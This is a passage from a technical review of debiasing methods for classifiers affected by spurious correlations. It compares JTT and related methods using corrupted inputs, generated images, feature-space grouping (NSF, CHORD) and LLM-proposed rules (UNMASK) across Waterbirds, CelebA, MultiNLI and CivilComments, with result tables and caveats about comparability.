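On Waterbirds, Kuang and colleagues first used a small network without pretraining. Shuffling raised LfF's worst-group accuracy from 50.0% to 54.5%, still below ERM's 56.5%. With shuffling, DisEnt was the only one of the four methods that clearly beat ERM, as its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 68.0%.

The results were better on BAR, which links six actions to typical places, and NICO, which links animals to typical surroundings. Shuffling improved all four methods on both datasets, by 0.7 to 16.6 points, and all the shuffled versions beat ERM.

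They also tested JTT with larger networks. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Corruption | ERM | JTT, intact | JTT, corrupted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Shuffled patches | 31.0% | 65.3% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| CelebA | Greyscale | 45.6% | 73.1% | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| CivilComments | Shuffled words | 50.9% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.2% |
| MultiNLI | Shuffled words | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.7% | 78.7% |

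The 17-point gain on Waterbirds is probably not typical. Liu and colleagues reported 86.7% for plain JTT. Kuang and colleagues say they used exactly the same settings, but their plain JTT scored 21 points lower, and their corrupted version also fell short of 86.7%. The 2.5-point gain that Puli and colleagues found is likely a better guide to what corruption adds to a well-tuned JTT.

The CelebA result is surprising because the task is to recognise hair colour, and blond hair is still lighter than dark hair in greyscale. The biased model could therefore still use much of the information about hair colour. Corruption helped anyway, perhaps because it only had to make hair colour harder to use than the cues that reveal gender.

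On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, the corrupted version gains 6.4 points but stays far below group DRO. On MultiNLI, ERM did better than either version of JTT. Comparisons should therefore always include ERM as well as the uncorrupted method.

### Restricting the network instead of its input

A biased model can also be trained on intact inputs if its design prevents it from learning the meaning. For images, the model can be a network with a small receptive field, where each feature depends on only a small area. Like patch shuffling, this requires knowing that the semantic features are large and the nuisance is visible locally. But, as Puli and colleagues note, the filters must be very small, whereas shuffling works with any standard network. A small receptive field also cannot replace masking or filtering that relies on differences in position, frequency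 or brightness.

One way to build a biased model for text is to train a language model on very few examples and hope that it learns only superficial cues. In the HANS experiments of Xiong and colleagues, this required no knowledge of the nuisance, but the resulting model helped less than one based on hand-made measures of word overlap. They did not test shuffled words, so the comparison doesn't show whether corruption would help more or less than either method.

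### Generating more strongly biased images

Another approach, *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025), makes the training data more biased. It trains a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, to generate pictures of each class. If 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear on water, most generated waterbirds should too. The biased model trains only on generated images, so it cannot memorise the rare real ones that conflict with the bias.

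The researchers then either use this biased model to sort the real images into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting groups for group DRO, or substitute it for the biased model in LfF. On the original Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.8% with group DRO on the inferred groups and 91.6% with LfF, compared with 91.4% for group DRO with true group labels. On BFFHQ, a set of faces in which age matches gender 99.5% of the time, accuracy on bias-conflicting images was 60.1% with ERM, 74.7% with group DRO and 70.9% with LfF.

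Ciranni and colleagues report higher scores on Waterbirds than the 89.0% that Puli and colleagues obtained with shuffled patches and JTT, and say they did not use a validation set to regularise their models. But the later stages of training also differ, so we can't conclude from the scores that generated images produce a better biased model. A direct test would be to train a biased model on shuffled images and use it in the same two procedures.

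Group labels may also have informed the choice of some settings. The paper specifies 1,000 generated images per class, but its comparison of sample sizes reports 89.1% for 1,000 images and 90.8% for 2,000, and the main result is 90.8%. That result also matches the best of several settings for how strongly the class label guides generation. Identifying these settings as the best would have required group labels.

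Ciranni and colleagues report that the biased model distinguished bias-aligned from bias-conflicting images with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. Labeling every training image bias-aligned would give higher accuracy, at 95% and 99.5% respectively. The share of bias-conflicting images that the model finds would be more informative.

Generated images still contain the bird. If every generated waterbird appears on water, bird and background predict the label equally well, and the biased model will rely more on the background than on the bird only if the background is easier to learn. An ERM biased model depends on the same assumption. The method also assumes a correlation of about 95% or more. If most examples were bias-neutral, most generated ones probably would be too, and the biased model would learn the target from them.

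The method takes much more compute than shuffling. Training the diffusion model on BFFHQ's 19,200 images took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, and image quality may suffer on very small datasets. The method seems safe when there is no bias to remove. On ordinary CIFAR-10, it scored 84.2%, versus 83.3% for ERM.

### Finding the groups without a biased model

Some recent methods skip the biased model and look for bias-conflicting examples in the features of an ordinary ERM network. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate the average feature vector of each class and find the examples that lie closer to another class's average than to their own. In Waterbirds, these should mainly be birds on the wrong background.

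The NSF method averages the two subgroups of each class with equal weight to estimate where the class's centre would be without the bias. It learns to rescale each feature so that examples move towards these centres, then trains a new final layer on equal numbers of examples from both subgroups. Once the features are extracted, this takes seconds.

The accompanying theory shows when the method can find the right examples. Suppose the semantic feature is +1 or −1, and the nuisance feature is +B or −B and matches the label with probability ρ. A bias-conflicting example lies closer to the wrong centre exactly when

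(2ρ − 1)B² > 1.

At ρ = 0.95, B only has to exceed 1.05, so a nuisance slightly stronger than the semantic feature is enough. B must exceed 1.41 at ρ = 0.75 and 3.2 at ρ = 0.55. Li and colleagues acknowledge that NSF may not suit weaker biases, where corruption had its clearest advantage over plain JTT.

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHORD, which looks for the groups in several feature spaces. It uses frozen networks with different pretraining, each of which gives a candidate split of every class, and tests each split in the ERM model's own features. It reduces the difference between the two subgroups and keeps the outlying examples that return to their correct class. CHORD then retrains the final layer, giving more weight to examples with more support.

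NSF and CHORD start from the same kind of ERM model and use the same data, so their worst-group accuracies are comparable.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| NSF | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| CHORD | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% |

The additional networks clearly matter. When Li and colleagues replaced their proposed splits with random ones on CelebA, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 75.3%.

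However, these scores are not comparable with those of corrupted JTT. NSF and CHORD train on the validation images, though without their group labels. Because the Waterbirds validation set is balanced, retraining the final layer on it should weaken the model's reliance on the background even without a good way to find groups. JTT uses the validation images and their group labels only to choose settings, so it doesn't train on balanced data.

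The CivilComments scores differ between papers for other reasons too. Group DRO reaches 80.2% in Kuang and colleagues' experiments but 69.9% in the comparison that accompanies NSF and CHORD, possibly because the papers define the groups differently.

#### Stronger pretrained networks

The problem persists with more capable pretrained networks. With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 79.0% on Waterbirds and only 39.7% on CelebA. The CelebA figure was lower than with the older ResNet-50. CHORD raised the two accuracies to 89.4% and 87.4%. On Waterbirds, NSF raised a smaller transformer's worst-group accuracy from 67.1% to 89.1%.

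Puli et al. and Kuang et al. used ResNets for their image experiments with corrupted photographs, so their results do not show how much corruption would add to a transformer. CHORD could offer a way to measure this. In one experiment, its splits were based on the classification errors of simple models instead of distances between features. Another split could be based on the errors of a biased model trained on corrupted inputs, but the researchers did not try this.

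#### Asking a language model to name the nuisance

A biased model shows which examples conflict with a nuisance but not what the nuisance is. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give a language model unlabelled examples and ask it to propose superficial patterns as short computer programs. For example, a program might check whether a hypothesis contains a negation word.

The procedure keeps patterns that are linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. To check whether the classifier uses a pattern, it removes the pattern from some examples without changing their meaning and measures how the predictions change. This check matters because the word "never" could be associated with contradiction in the data without affecting a particular model. Of the ten patterns tested for each model, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six.

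The programs also sort the training data into groups, which can replace human group labels when retraining the final layer. Ravuru and Srivastava report gains of up to 12.6 points on HANS. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 70.1%, the same as with hand-labelled groups.

This approach needs no prior knowledge of the nuisance, and a person can read each rule and reject it if necessary. But a program can only check for a pattern that the language model has proposed and can express in code. This is easy for negation and word overlap, but much harder for the faint traces a hospital leaves in its X-rays. Shuffling or masking can preserve such traces without anyone having to describe them.

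### Which source suits which task

The sources differ mainly in what the user has to know or assume.

| Source | What it relies on | Extra work | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance labels | Somebody recorded the right nuisance | Labelling the training data | Nuisances that nobody recorded |
| ERM model on intact inputs | The nuisance is easier to learn than the target | One more model, and careful tuning | Weak correlations and many bias-neutral examples |
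| Restricted network | The nuisance is local or simple | Designing or tuning the network | Semantic features that are also local or simple |
| Corrupted inputs | Someone knows the form of the semantic features, and the nuisance survives their removal | One more model, and a choice of corruption | Meaning and nuisance that share the same form |
| Generated images | A very strong correlation, and a nuisance that is easier to learn | Hours of training a generator | Small datasets and rare nuisances |
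| Groups in ERM features | The nuisance dominates the features, which also contain the target | Seconds to minutes after feature extraction | Weak biases, or target features that the network never learned |
| Rules from a language model | A short program can detect the nuisance | Many language-model queries | Nuisances without a simple description |

Reliable nuisance labels are the natural first choice if they exist, because they avoid both leakage and nuisance loss. Without them, the user still has several good options if the correlation is strong and widespread. On the original Waterbirds, a well-tuned JTT with intact images comes within a few points of the corrupted version, and NSF is quick to try if suitable held-out data are available.

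Corrupting inputs makes more sense when the correlation is weak or affects a minority of examples, because a biased model trained on intact inputs then tends to learn the target. The user must also be able to remove the semantic content while keeping the nuisance, which is easier for a heart in a known position than for a bird's plumage.

If nobody knows whether the data contain a spurious correlation, the training method matters as much as the source of the biased model. Importance weighting reduces to ERM when the biased model finds no cue. LfF does not, and on unbiased photographs it remained more than ten points behind ERM even with shuffled inputs.
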